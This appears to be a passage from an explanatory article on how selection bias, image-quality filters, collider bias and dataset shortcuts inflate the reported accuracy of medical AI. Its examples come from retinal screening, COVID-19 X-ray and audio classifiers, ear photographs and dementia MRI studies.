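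Other datasets differ. *Prevalence of diabetic retinopathy and diabetic macular edema*, a study of American Indians and Alaska Natives, followed up 799 patients with ungradable images who later had a full eye examination. It concludes that sight-threatening disease was not substantially more common among them, though milder retinopathy might have been. Accuracy is an average of sensitivity and specificity weighted by prevalence, so one can calculate prevalence from the figures in *DeepFundus*. For drusen, small deposits under the retina, it comes to about 14% in the poor images and 30% in the good ones, so removing the poor images would have made drusen more common in that dataset.

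### Missed cases at one hospital

Li and colleagues' figures from a hospital in Inner Mongolia show the errors that a quality filter can hide. Their AI system detects retinal breaks and lattice degeneration, a thinning at the edge of the retina that can lead to breaks. Developers had built all such systems for wide-angle photographs using only good images. The table gives the published results and the numbers of missed cases and false alarms calculated from them.

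| | Good images | Poor images | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 2,643 | 317 | 2,960 |
| Images with the condition | 156 (5.9%) | 45 (14.2%) | 201 (6.8%) |
| Sensitivity | 96.2% | 53.3% | 86.6% |
| Missed cases | 6 | 21 | 27 |
| Specificity | 97.6% | 67.3% | 94.6% |
| False alarms | 60 | 89 | 149 |
| AUC | 0.990 | 0.635 | 0.947 |

Poor images made up 11% of the total but accounted for 21 of the 27 missed cases and more than half of the false alarms. A developer who tested only on good images would have reported a sensitivity of 96.2%, almost 10 percentage points higher than the hospital would get if the system read every image.

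About half of that gap arises because the condition was more common in the poor images. If it had been as rare there as in the good images, the poor images would have included about 19 cases instead of 45, and overall sensitivity would have been about 92%. The filter removed 11% of the images but 22% of the cases, so the share of images a filter removes does not reliably indicate its effect on the score.

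### Missing information or missing training

A model may do worse on poor images for two reasons. The image may lack the information, as when a cloudy lens hides the lesion, and no model could find it without a better photograph. Or the information may be there, but the model has not learnt to interpret images of that kind, which different training data would fix. If a filter selects images only by how they look, P(Y | X) stays correct for the images that pass, as in the simulation of tumour size by Dockès and colleagues, but a model trained on them has learnt nothing about the images removed.

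A model's errors on poor images can suggest whether the lesions were invisible or the training was inadequate. If a lesion isn't visible, the model should fall back on the low prevalence of the disease and clear the patient, so it should miss more cases without raising more false alarms. Liu and colleagues found roughly this pattern when they ran a certified AI system on images from a community screening study. Its sensitivity for drusen was 85% on good images and 49% on poor ones, while its specificity was about 98% on both. By contrast, the system in Inner Mongolia flagged a third of the poor images that showed no breaks or lattice degeneration. It seems to have classified blur or shadow as disease, which suggests a gap in training. But it also missed nearly half of the cases in the poor images, and some of those may have been invisible.

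Human readers provide a more direct check. In *Customizing AI‐based screening with real‐world data*, Poschkamp, Kantz and colleagues (2025) photographed patients' eyes at a German diabetes centre without dilating the pupils. An ophthalmologist found the photographs analysable for 1,217 of the 1,618 patients who had them. The other quarter's images apparently held too little information for an expert as well.

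Several teams have tested the training explanation by changing which images a model learns from. In *Rethinking retinal image quality*, Yii, Dutt and colleagues (2022) treated the minimum quality of training images as a tunable setting. They trained a model to grade diabetic retinopathy at different quality thresholds, then tested it on high-quality and on degraded images. The best results came from training sets that included some degraded images. A model trained only on high-quality images did worse in every test, even on high-quality images. Part of this gap may arise because the study compared one fixed choice of training set with the best of several.

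Liu and colleagues also found that adding images of merely adequate quality to the training set could help, and that the best models were generally trained on a mix of images similar to that of the test set. However, their evidence for diabetic retinopathy is limited. The reported sensitivities are all multiples of 0.025, which suggests that the test set had only about 40 images with the disease.

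Removing the worst images seems to matter less. *AdvBlur* (2025) dropped all photographs in the "reject" class from its training data, and average accuracy on three outside datasets did not improve. The paper's explanation is that its training method already handles poor images. Another possibility is that unusable images neither help nor harm a model much, while slightly degraded ones are worth keeping.

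Larger models still lose accuracy on poor images, but less than smaller models do. *Is Dataset Quality Still a Concern in Diagnosis Using Large Foundation Model?* (2024) tested RETFound, a model pre-trained on a very large collection of retinal images. Its AUC for grading diabetic retinopathy was 0.851 on images of usable quality and 0.803 on low-quality ones. For classifying five groups of eye disease, it was 0.894 on high-quality images and 0.879 on low-quality ones. A smaller conventional network lost more accuracy on poor images in both tasks.

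### Recognising an unreadable photograph

A model that cannot interpret a photograph may still be safe to use if it can detect the problem and withhold a result. *AIROGS* (De Vente, Vermeer and colleagues, 2022) tested this ability in a contest to detect glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve. All 101,442 training photographs were gradable, but human graders had found 1,554 of the 11,290 test photographs ungradable. The software had to identify these as well as detect glaucoma.

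The best entry at spotting ungradable photographs had an AUC of 0.99. At a setting that passed 97% of gradable photographs, it caught 90% of the ungradable ones, compared with 95% for the human graders. To make up for the lack of ungradable training examples, its developers searched the training set for photographs that were almost ungradable and picked 600 by hand, which the rules allowed. Another team made its own by blurring good photographs and altering their brightness and colour. The contest therefore shows that a filter can work without officially ungradable training images, but it doesn't show that developers can ignore image quality.

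AIROGS also does not show how well a model trained on good photographs diagnoses glaucoma from bad ones. The ungradable photographs had no glaucoma label, so the glaucoma scores cover only the 9,736 gradable ones. The best entry had a sensitivity of 85% at a specificity of 95% on the gradable photographs, about the same as the human graders.

### Retake or refer

Li and colleagues propose that, instead of discarding poor images, clinics use a filter that alerts the photographer while the patient is still in the room. If a second photograph also failed, the clinic would refer the patient to an ophthalmologist. This is a good argument for filtering at the point of use, because a new photograph can fix a technical fault, and a patient whose lens is too cloudy to photograph probably needs an ophthalmologist anyway. Liu and colleagues trained a model to distinguish these two causes of blur, so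 that photographers would know when another attempt was pointless. It achieved an AUC of 0.95 on external images.

The figures from Inner Mongolia make it possible to estimate the burden of referral. The table is based on the assumptions that the filter agrees with the specialists about every image and that retaking the photographs does not help.

| What happens to the 317 poor images | Cases found, of 201 | Sensitivity | People without the condition referred |
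|---|---|---|---|
| The AI system reads them | 174 | 86.6% | 149 |
| The clinic refers them all | 195 | 97.0% | 332 |
| Nobody follows them up | 150 | 74.6% | 60 |

The last column treats each image as one person. Referring all the poor images finds 21 more cases than letting the system read everything, but it requires 204 more referrals, or about ten for each extra case. Some of the other patients referred may have a different eye disease. A developer who tested only good images would report a sensitivity of 96.2%, which is close to that of referring all the poor images but doesn't account for the referrals required. If nobody follows up the rejected images, the true sensitivity is 74.6%.

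Poschkamp and colleagues tested IDx-DR, the first autonomous AI system for diabetic retinopathy to win approval in the United States, on 1,716 patients. An ophthalmologist also examined every patient through dilated pupils, so the team knew the diagnosis even where the photographs had failed. IDx-DR gave no result for 571 patients. It rejected the images of 438 for poor quality, and the other 133 lacked the necessary photographs. Its sensitivity for more than mild retinopathy was 90.2% among patients with a result, but 52.7% if every case without a result counts as missed. These figures imply that 130 of the 313 cases were among the 571 patients without a result, so disease was more common in that group (23%) than among patients with a result (16%).

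A clinic would refer the patients without a result, so neither sensitivity reflects what would happen in practice. The clinic would then miss only 18 of the 313 cases, two of them severe, but it would refer 900 patients, more than half of those screened. Dilating the pupils would probably have reduced the number of referrals.

A second program, RetCAD, analysed the same photographs and advised rejecting images from only 120 patients. It also produced a score for every image, however poor. At the manufacturer's threshold, its sensitivity was 70.4% among patients with photographs. At a much lower threshold, sensitivity rose to 93.6%, and the clinic would have referred 766 patients and again missed two severe cases. Scoring every image with a low threshold can therefore perform comparably to a strict filter, although the team chose the threshold on the same patients, which inflates the result.

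### Ungradable images in ordinary clinics

Google's work in Thailand shows that a quality filter can have different effects in a dataset and in a clinic. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (Ruamviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues, 2019) reports a test of the company's system on 25,326 gradable photographs from the national screening programme. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) describes nurses' later use of the system in 11 clinics, where its quality threshold was often unsuited to local conditions and it rejected 21% of the images.

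*Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, an article in MIT Technology Review, describes nurses who photographed dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. Patients whose images were rejected had to see a specialist elsewhere on another day, which frustrated nurses when they could see no sign of disease in the rejected image. *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020) explains that Google then changed the procedure so that eye specialists reviewed rejected images alongside the patient's records before deciding on a referral.

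*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Ruamviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) reported a later, larger Thai study. The system had a sensitivity of 91.4% and a specificity of 95.4% for vision-threatening retinopathy. Of 7,651 patients, 31.5% needed a referral for retinopathy, swelling of the macula, poor eyesight or an ungradable image. The study still excluded people whose eyes could not be photographed.

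The share of unusable images varies widely elsewhere. The table draws on the German and Thai studies, *Diabetic retinopathy at diagnosis of type 2 diabetes in Scotland*, *Validation of an Automated Screening System for Diabetic Retinopathy* for Spain, a Temple University study reported by The Hospitalist in 2024, and *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* (2025) for India.

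| Setting | Share unusable |
|---|---|
| Scotland, first screening after diagnosis | 7.6% of people |
| Spain, ten primary care centres | 11.6% of images |
| Thailand, 11 clinics, Google's system | 21% of images |
| Philadelphia, nine primary care sites | 42.5% of images |
| Philadelphia, two eye clinics | 14.5% of images |
| Germany, diabetes centre, IDx-DR | 25.5% of patients |
| Germany, same photographs, RetCAD | 7.0% of patients |
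| India, health centre, human graders | 7.3% of eyes |
| India, same eyes, AI system | 0.6% of eyes |

This is partly due to who took the pictures. In Philadelphia, a trained photographer took them at the eye clinics, while medical assistants took them in primary care. A few of the assistants' pictures showed an eyelid or the curtains. Such AI is supposed to be most useful in primary care.

A low rejection rate can also mean that a filter is too lenient. The Indian system rejected only four of 686 eyes. Human graders found 50 of the 686 ungradable, and the system recognised only 8% of these. Of the 50, 21 had cataracts. A patient with a cataract could therefore get an all-clear based on a photograph that a human grader would have refused to grade.

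Most people with an ungradable photograph turn out to have no retinopathy. Of 3,567 people in Scotland whose first screening images were ungradable, 62% had no retinopathy at their next screening, 10% had some and 28% had ungradable images again. This supports repeating the photograph before referral, at least if the clinic can do so soon.

Recent evaluations still leave failed images out of their scores. *Clinical validation of artificial intelligence algorithms* (2026) excluded 442 of its 2,094 images (21%), for several reasons, before calculating accuracy. *Real-world validation of an AI-based non-mydriatic fundus camera* (2026), a study in Liberia, reports accuracy for referable retinopathy among people with gradable images. Such figures are correct for a clinic that applies the same filter, but only for the patients who pass it. The clinic also needs to know how many patients the filter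 will exclude and how many of those are ill.

### Complete health records

Developers who use health records face a similar choice about incomplete records. They may keep only patients who have had certain tests, as in the sepsis study that required a troponin result. *Hidden in plain sight* (Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues, 2014) cites a study in which only 59.7% of 122,270 otherwise eligible patients had sufficient data.

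To find out who such rules favour, Rusanov and colleagues studied 10,000 patients who had received an anaesthetic at three New York hospitals. They measured health using the anaesthetist's assessment, made partly by examining the patient, because it did not depend on the record being complete. They counted the days in the previous year on which each patient had a laboratory result or a medication order. After adjustment for age, sex, diagnosis, procedure and type of admission, patients with a disease that constantly threatened their life had 5.05 times as many days with laboratory results as healthy patients, and 6.85 times as many with medication orders.

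The study did not apply a filter, but one could have changed the mix of patients. About 30% of the patients had severe or life-threatening disease. If a rule kept 70% of them and 40% of the others, the severe group's share of the dataset would rise to 42%. A quarter of all the patients had no laboratory results in that year and more than half had no medication orders, so even a rule requiring just one laboratory result and one medication order would exclude most people.

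Patients can have full records for reasons other than illness. Those whose main diagnosis was a complication of pregnancy or childbirth had laboratory results on an average of 6.3 days, compared with 3.3 for those with tumours. Inpatients had results on 7.2 days and outpatients on 2.1. A rule that requires complete records selects people whom doctors test often, whether because they are very ill, pregnant or already in hospital.

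The rule can also affect the sick and the healthy differently. *Promises and pitfalls of electronic health record analysis* points out that people with diabetes see their doctor fairly regularly and so tend to have similar amounts of data. People without diabetes may have a test result mainly because a doctor was worried about something else. A dataset that requires the test would then compare ordinary diabetic patients with unusually unwell controls, whereas the controls in many imaging datasets are healthy volunteers. The same paper warns that insurance claims data may over-represent healthy people, since those who are already ill can find it harder to get insurance.

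A model trained on complete records will also be used on patients whose records are incomplete. A doctor can order the missing test, but this costs money and may not help a patient who seems well. If the software instead estimates the missing result from the training data, the estimate is based on people who were sick enough to be tested.

*Constructing Epidemiologic Cohorts from Electronic Health Record Data* accepts that studies should exclude patients with too little data, but warns that this favours less healthy people. It suggests including only patients who receive primary care from the organisation that holds the records, because their records are more likely to cover most of their health. This would make gaps in the records easier to interpret, but at the University of California, Los Angeles, it would have excluded 78% of the eligible patients who had not joined the biobank.

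## False associations created by selection

Selection can also link a disease to an unrelated feature when both affect a person's chance of entering the dataset. *Collider bias undermines our understanding of COVID-19 disease risk and severity* defines a collider as a variable that two others influence. Being in the dataset is such a variable, so researchers call the distortion collider bias. They also call it Berkson's bias, after the statistician Joseph Berkson, especially when the dataset consists of hospital patients.

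### A trait that seems to rule out a disease

Suppose a disease and a trait, such as a hernia, each affect 10% of 10,000 people, independently of each other. A hospital admits everyone who has either.

| | Trait | No trait | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| No disease | 900 | 8,100 (not admitted) | 9,000 |

Of the 1,900 people admitted, 1,000 have the disease, and 10% of these have the trait, the same share as in the population. The other 900 all have the trait, because it is the only reason they were admitted. A model trained on these patients would predict that everyone without the trait has the disease, and that people with the trait have a 10% risk. In the population, the risk is 10% with or without the trait.

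If the model flagged everyone without the trait and no one else, it would have a sensitivity of 90%, a specificity of 100% and an AUC of 0.95 among the hospital's patients. Among all 10,000 people, its sensitivity would still be 90%, but it would also flag 8,100 of the 9,000 people without the disease, so its specificity would be 10% and its AUC 0.50, no better than chance.

Selection multiplies each cell of the table by that group's chance of entry. The odds ratio, which measures how strongly the disease and the trait go together, therefore changes as follows:

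odds ratio in dataset = odds ratio in population × [P(S=1 | both) × P(S=1 | neither)] / [P(S=1 | disease only) × P(S=1 | trait only)]

In the example, people with neither condition are never admitted, so the odds ratio falls from 1 to 0. Less extreme selection also has a large effect. If the disease and the trait each led to admission half the time, and 5% of people were admitted for some other reason, the odds ratio would be about 0.14. Selection causes no distortion if the disease multiplies the chance of admission by the same amount in people with and without the trait, because the chances in the formula then cancel out.

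*Healthcare utilization is a collider* gives an imaginary example in which medical students look for a link between gout and rheumatoid arthritis. Those who check 10,000 random patient charts find none. Those who check only patients at the rheumatology clinic, where either disease is a reason to attend, conclude that gout might protect against arthritis.

### Detecting COVID-19 from a voice recording

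Collider bias can also exaggerate a real association. For *Audio-based AI classifiers show no evidence of improved COVID-19 screening*, Coppock, Nicholson and colleagues (2022) collected recordings from 67,842 people in the United Kingdom, 23,514 of whom had tested positive for COVID-19. Many participants came from the national testing programme, where most people were tested because they had symptoms. Infected people without symptoms were therefore unlikely to enter the dataset. The correlation between infection and symptoms was 0.66 among participants, compared with an estimated 0.15 in the general population.

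Enrichment explains part of that difference, because the correlation between symptoms and infection depends on prevalence. In one simulation, the team assumed that 65% of infected people and 20% of others have symptoms. At those rates, the correlation is 0.15 when 2% of people are infected and about 0.45 when 35% are, as in the dataset. Selection by symptoms would have to account for the rest of the difference.

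The team's best audio model had an AUC of 0.85 on a random split. On a test set resampled to resemble the general population, its AUC was 0.73, compared with 0.76 for a simple model that used only reported symptoms and demographic data. When the team matched infected and uninfected participants on age, gender and symptoms, the audio model's AUC fell to 0.62.

Selection accounts for roughly the fall from 0.85 to 0.73. The score falls further, to 0.62, because COVID-19 causes coughs and matching removes that real association too. This lower score shows that the recordings add little to what people can report themselves. Coppock and colleagues found 93 earlier papers on such classifiers, 44 of which had reported performance above 0.90.

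### Sick and healthy patients from different sources

Developers can create a false association more directly by taking images of sick patients from one source and images of healthy patients from another. In the formula, "trait" then means coming from the first source. Nobody in the dataset has only the disease or only the trait, so the odds ratio is infinite and the source predicts the diagnosis perfectly.

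In 2020, when chest X-rays of COVID-19 patients were scarce, researchers often combined small public collections of them with older datasets of other patients. In *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate*, Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2020) found 2,212 papers and reviewed the 61 that met their standards for documentation. They judged none of the models fit for clinical use and rated 45 of the studies at high risk of bias in the choice of participants. In 16 studies, the comparison group came from a dataset of children aged one to five with pneumonia, so a model could score well by telling children from adults.

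The review also describes "Frankenstein" datasets, which are assembled from other datasets and released under new names. One team tested its model on what it thought was external data, but the test set included both datasets it had trained on.

In *A Critic Evaluation of Methods for COVID-19 Automatic Detection from X-Ray Images*, Maguolo and Nanni (2020) blacked out the centre of each X-ray, hiding most of the lungs, and trained a network to identify which of four datasets the image came from. It could tell any two datasets apart with an AUC of at least 0.92. In most COVID-19 studies, all the positive images came from one of these datasets, so a model could have identified them by their source, without using the lungs.

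In a stricter test, still with the lungs hidden, they trained the network to distinguish the COVID-19 images from two of the other datasets, then tested it on new COVID-19 images and the third dataset. A fair test should have given an AUC of about 0.5, but the three versions gave 0.68, 0.62 and 0.36, with the lowest for the children's X-rays. The network had apparently learned to recognise the comparison datasets it had seen and to label nearly everything else as COVID-19.

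In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) examined models trained on whole images. The COVID-positive images came from an online collection of 408 X-rays, many cropped from scientific papers, and the negative images came from a single American hospital. The models lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from Spain. Simpler models did no better, and counting only Spanish patients with visible signs of COVID-19 as positive did not improve the results.

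The team then edited the images to see what the models relied on. They swapped the left and right side markers between a COVID-19-negative X-ray and a positive one. The negative image's predicted odds of COVID-19 rose by a factor of about a million, while the positive image's fell by a factor of about 280. In another negative image, moving the shoulders to the top, where they tended to be in positive images, raised the odds about 700-fold.

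Models trained on the Spanish images also did poorly on outside data, even though the positive and negative images both came from the Valencia area. The two groups came from different collections and periods.

### Chest X-ray datasets that a network can tell apart

Neural networks can also easily tell apart the large chest X-ray datasets that researchers still use. Two studies from 2025 trained networks to identify which of four datasets an image came from: CheXpert, MIMIC-CXR and ChestX-ray14, which are American, and PadChest, which is Spanish. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, report an overall sensitivity of 98.5%, compared with 25% for random guessing.

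In *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging*, Dack and Dai (2025) looked for the features responsible. They sampled 100,000 images from each dataset, converted them to the same format and size, and kept each patient's images together when splitting the data. The table gives the average F1 score, which combines the share of a dataset's images that the network identifies correctly with the share of its guesses for that dataset that are right.

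| What the network could see | F1 score |
|---|---|
| Chest, with markers in the top corners covered | 99.3% |
| Lungs and heart only | 99.0% |
| Outlines of the organs | 88.6% |
| Chest, shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels | 93.7% |
| Chest, with all pixels shuffled | 62.5% |

Shuffling the pixels destroys every shape and leaves only the mix of light and dark, yet the network still did far better than chance. Cropping out text markers is therefore not enough to hide an image's source. Randomly altering the brightness and texture of the training images barely helped either.

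A model can use an image's source to predict the diagnosis only if the two are correlated. Merging datasets usually creates such a correlation, because prevalence differs between them. In Rafferty and Rajan's selection of images, pneumonia accounts for about 9% of the labels in MIMIC-CXR and 2% in ChestX-ray14. By their label counts, a model trained on all four datasets could reach an AUC of about 0.67 for pneumonia just by recognising the source.

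The same study trained seven kinds of network on each dataset and tested them on all four. The table gives the AUC for one of these, DenseNet-161, averaged over five conditions and a "no finding" label.

| Trained on | CheXpert | MIMIC-CXR | ChestX-ray14 | PadChest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | 0.85 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.77 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.48 | 0.49 |
| ChestX-ray14 | 0.52 | 0.65 | 0.92 | 0.72 |
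| PadChest | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.94 |

Many networks flagged almost everyone in a new dataset as positive. One trained on ChestX-ray14 had a sensitivity of 99.9% and a specificity of 0.1% on MIMIC-CXR.

These losses are too large to blame on shortcuts without more evidence. The same software labelled CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, so an AUC of 0.50 between them is surprisingly poor and may partly reflect a technical mismatch. Results also varied widely between networks. ResNet101, trained on MIMIC-CXR, scored 0.86 on PadChest, where DenseNet-161 scored 0.49. Patients, scanners and label errors also differ between the datasets. Two radiologists each agreed with only 49% to 59% of the labels they checked in CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR.

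Shortcuts can also arise within one hospital. For example, a chest drain can indicate that doctors have already diagnosed and treated a collapsed lung. In brain scans for dementia, contrast agent or blur can also indicate the diagnosis.

### Diagnosing ear disease without the eardrum

Xu, Habib and colleagues (2025), in *Towards reliable use of artificial intelligence to classify otitis media*, studied three public datasets of photographs taken inside the ear. They covered the eardrum and almost everything else in each photograph with a black ellipse, then trained four networks to distinguish normal from abnormal ears. The table gives the range of AUCs across the networks.

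| Training dataset | Eardrum visible, same dataset | Eardrum hidden, same dataset | Eardrum hidden, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chile | 0.97 to 1.00 | 0.93 to 0.97 | 0.45 to 0.76 |
| Ohio | 0.99 to 1.00 | 0.91 to 0.95 | 0.33 to 0.54 |
| Türkiye | 0.84 to 0.88 | 0.45 to 0.59 | 0.28 to 0.66 |

The Turkish dataset produced the lowest scores when the eardrum was visible, but it was the only one in which hiding the eardrum reduced the networks' performance to near chance. Networks trained on it also performed well on the Chilean photographs when the eardrum was visible, with AUCs of 0.88 to 0.94.

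Duplicates explain part of the Chilean result, but not all of it. Just over half of the test images had a near-identical copy in the training set. With the eardrum hidden, the networks had AUCs of 0.91 to 0.93 on these images and 0.73 to 0.82 on the rest. In the Ohio dataset, the style of the photograph indicated the diagnosis. One group of 117 similar-looking images contained only normal ears, while another group of 90 mostly showed ears with fluid behind the eardrum.

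A model using only one measure of colour, the variation in saturation across the photograph, also predicted disease, with an AUC of 0.89 in the Chilean dataset and 0.87 in the Ohio one. It would have passed external validation, even though saturation depends heavily on lighting and camera settings. The measure may still be partly relevant to disease, because the team appears to have calculated it from the whole photograph, including the eardrum, and earwax or fluid can change the colours there.

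### Shortcuts compared with spectrum bias

A model tested on too many severe cases may still have learned real signs of disease. If its sensitivity for mild cases stays the same in the clinic, its overall sensitivity there cannot fall below that figure. A model that relies only on a shortcut has no such minimum, because it does no better than chance in a new hospital where the shortcut feature is unrelated to the disease, and worse than chance where the association is reversed.

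If the original dataset includes even a few mild cases, a developer can measure the model's sensitivity for them separately. But if every sick patient comes from one source and every healthy patient from another, no subgroup or further test set from those sources can show whether the model is detecting the disease or the source.

### Checks that can reveal a shortcut

A simple first step is to tabulate diagnoses by hospital, scanner, date, age and sex. Such a table would have revealed the comparison groups of young children. But it requires information that many public datasets lack and many papers omit. Of the 37 deep-learning papers that Roberts and colleagues reviewed, 26 did not report the demographics of their training and test sets.

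Developers can look for unrecorded shortcuts by hiding the part of each image that shows the disease and training a network on the rest. If the network still scores well, the dataset probably contains a shortcut, though a model trained on whole images may not use it. To check, a developer can edit the suspected feature, as DeGrave and colleagues did with the side markers, and see whether the prediction changes more than it does after random edits of the same size.

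Matching, as in the COVID-19 audio study, shows how well a model performs when known features can no longer help it. It works only for features that someone recorded. Coppock and colleagues suspected that other features, such as background sound or unreported symptoms, partly explained even the remaining AUC of 0.62.

External validation is more informative if each new source supplies both sick and healthy patients. It can still miss a shortcut that the sources share, such as colour saturation in the ear photographs. DeGrave and colleagues found that differences in patients' position also carried over between their datasets, so even the performance that remained in Spain may not have come entirely from signs of disease. For COVID-19, Roberts and colleagues recommend testing models on X-rays from before the pandemic. Every positive result on these X-rays must be false, so the test measures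 specificity but not sensitivity.

Collecting sick and healthy patients from the same clinics, with the same equipment and over the same period, prevents a model from relying on the cruder shortcuts. Maguolo and Nanni cite a team that gathered its own X-rays of people with and without COVID-19 and reported an AUC of 0.80. This was much weaker than most results at the time, but it could not have been achieved by recognising which public dataset an image came from.

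## Dementia scans: research cohorts compared with clinics

Several kinds of selection bias act together on software that detects dementia from brain scans. Much of this software is trained on data from the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI), a North American research cohort that began in the early 2000s. ADNI's sites scan patients and healthy people under matching protocols, which removes many crude shortcuts that a model could use to tell the two groups apart. But the cohort differs from a memory clinic's patients in dementia prevalence, disease spectrum and general health, and its scans are cleaner than the clinic's.

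### Who gets into ADNI

Public agencies and drug companies fund ADNI to find measurements that track Alzheimer's disease, so it recruited the sort of people who join drug trials. A review of its early papers, *The Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative*, gives the original recruitment targets as 200 people with early Alzheimer's disease, 200 healthy controls and 400 people with mild cognitive impairment, which means measurable problems with memory or thinking that leave a person able to manage daily life.

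The protocol for the second phase of ADNI required new participants to be 55 to 90 years old, to speak English or Spanish, and to accept brain scans, a lumbar puncture and years of follow-up. Each also needed a study partner who could describe how well they coped. Healthy participants could not be depressed and had to recall enough of a short story, and the pass mark depended on their education.

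ADNI excluded people with a history of head injury, stroke, Parkinson's disease, alcohol abuse or serious psychiatric illness. Memory clinics see many such people and have to work out whether their symptoms come from Alzheimer's disease, the other condition or both. ADNI's sites also adjusted their scanners using a phantom, a standard test object used to check whether different machines produce comparable images.

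Developers usually narrow the cohort further by including only people with Alzheimer's disease and healthy controls. Under the cohort's original recruitment targets, this excludes the half of participants with mild cognitive impairment and leaves a sample in which 50% have Alzheimer's disease. *Machine learning of neuroimaging to diagnose cognitive impairment and dementia* (2018) reviewed 111 studies from 2006 to 2016, most of which compared these two groups and used ADNI data. Accuracy was highest for this comparison and poor for distinctions that involved mild impairment.

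The pattern persists in a 2026 review, *Review of deep learning models for Alzheimer’s disease detection*, which gives typical accuracies of 90% to 98% for distinguishing Alzheimer's disease from normal cognition, but often 60% to 85% for sorting people into more than two groups. Accuracy tends to fall with more groups anyway, because random guessing is right less often. Another, *Artificial Intelligence in Neurology*, warns that repeated scans of the same people can inflate results on ADNI if developers split the data by image instead of by patient.

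### The Freiburg memory clinic

Klöppel and colleagues (2015), in *Applying Automated MR-Based Diagnostic Methods to the Memory Clinic*, ran one of the first tests on patients from ordinary care. They trained a support vector machine, a standard classifier of the time, to distinguish Alzheimer's disease, frontotemporal dementia, Lewy body dementia and healthy ageing. The training data were more than 1,600 MRI scans from four memory clinics, ADNI and a similar Australian study.

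Over three years, the team screened 1,303 people referred to a clinic in Freiburg, Germany. Of these, 961 did not enter the study because their doctors saw no need for an MRI scan. Some had normal cognition, and others had a recent scan or an obvious cause of their symptoms, such as a stroke or severe depression. The main test of the software used 134 patients, 122 with Alzheimer's disease and 12 with frontotemporal dementia. The team also recruited 18 healthy people through advertisements. The table gives the AUC for telling each group from all the others.

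| Group | Training data | Freiburg |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy people | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.96 | 0.76 |
| Frontotemporal dementia | 0.97 | 0.78 |

The gap between 0.97 and 0.76 in the last column reflects the harder task of telling one dementia from another, not just from healthy ageing. Even 0.76 may overstate how well the software does this, because the "other" groups seem to include the 18 volunteers.

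The fall from 0.96 to 0.76 needs another explanation, since the task was nominally the same. The Freiburg scanner was new to the software, but the unchanged result for healthy people shows that the scans were still readable. A subtler effect is possible, because the clinic used a faster scanning method that can alter measured brain volumes. Poor images and additional brain disease don't seem to explain much either. Removing 24 low-quality scans or 34 patients with other brain damage barely changed how well the software distinguished Alzheimer's disease from frontotemporal dementia, although this is a weak test because only 12 patients had frontotemporal dementia.

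Selection probably affected both groups of patients. The training patients came from research studies with stricter entry rules. The Freiburg patients were unusually hard to diagnose, because doctors tended to send people with typical dementia for a CT scan during the same visit, and these people never entered the study. The software might have scored above 0.76 if it had been tested on all the clinic's dementia patients.

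The training result may also have been too high. Scans of the rarer dementias came from very few machines, so the classifier could have learned to recognise the machine. That shortcut would not help in Freiburg, where one scanner produced every image. The study does not separate this effect from that of choosing different patients, so selection may not account for the whole 0.20.

The diagnoses were also uncertain. The Freiburg doctors based them mainly on symptoms and tests, and had already seen the MRI scans. Restricting the analysis to patients whose diagnosis was supported by a PET scan did not change the AUCs, but many of the training labels lacked PET support too.

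The software also predicted whether people with mild cognitive impairment would develop dementia. Its AUC was 0.73 in Freiburg, compared with 0.80 in ADNI and 0.81 for the clinic's doctors. With only 28 people, these differences could easily be due to chance. At its default threshold, the software identified 3 of the 12 who developed dementia.

### Training on a clinic's own scans

Training and testing a model at the same clinic avoids a change of hospital between the two stages. Morin, Samper-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020), in *Accuracy of MRI Classification Algorithms in a Tertiary Memory Center*, took this approach with 239 patients at a Paris hospital. They used routine scans from four machines to train a separate classifier for each pair of diagnoses, and measured balanced accuracy by cross-validation.

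The results ranged from 52%, close to chance, for Lewy body dementia against late-onset Alzheimer's disease, to 90% for early-onset Alzheimer's disease against people who had memory complaints but normal test results. Results exceeded 80% for only a quarter of the pairs. Two neuroradiologists who saw only the scans scored 57% and 63% on the hardest pair. The scans therefore seem to contain little information that separates those two diseases, so a different training cohort would be unlikely to help much.

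When distinguishing frontotemporal dementia from Alzheimer's disease, the classifier scored 83% if Alzheimer's had begun before age 65 and 73% if it had begun later. Morin and colleagues compare this with 84% to 90% in research settings. They suggest the scores differed because research scans were more uniform, their own patients were at a slightly earlier stage, and one research study had confirmed its diagnoses after death. The gap is between 1 and 17 percentage points, and the part explained by selection by severity is therefore unknown.

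Even this clinical sample was heavily curated. It came from 992 consecutive patients who had had a lumbar puncture, which not every memory patient needs. The team excluded 342 for mixed disease, damage to the brain's blood vessels or an unclear diagnosis. It then dropped another 380 because their scans came from elsewhere. The first exclusion is more worrying because doctors might most want help with patients whose disease is mixed or unclear.

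### From ADNI to Dutch memory clinics

Bron, Klein and colleagues (2020) found a much smaller fall on an easy task in *Cross-Cohort Generalizability of Deep and Conventional Machine Learning for MRI-based Diagnosis*. They trained models to distinguish Alzheimer's disease from normal cognition in ADNI, then tested them on a biobank of patients from memory clinics at the eight Dutch university hospitals. The AUC fell from 0.940 to 0.896 for a support vector machine and from 0.933 to 0.876 for a neural network. For predicting who would progress from mild impairment to dementia, it fell from 0.756 to 0.665 and from 0.742 to 0.702 respectively, though the intervals were wide.

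The Dutch comparison group was more realistic than healthy volunteers because all 138 people in it had come to a clinic with memory complaints and turned out to have no measurable impairment. Bron and colleagues attribute the small size of the drop to the similar diagnostic criteria in the two cohorts. They list ADNI's strict cut-offs on cognitive scores, its more uniform scans and the different control groups among the possible causes of the drop.

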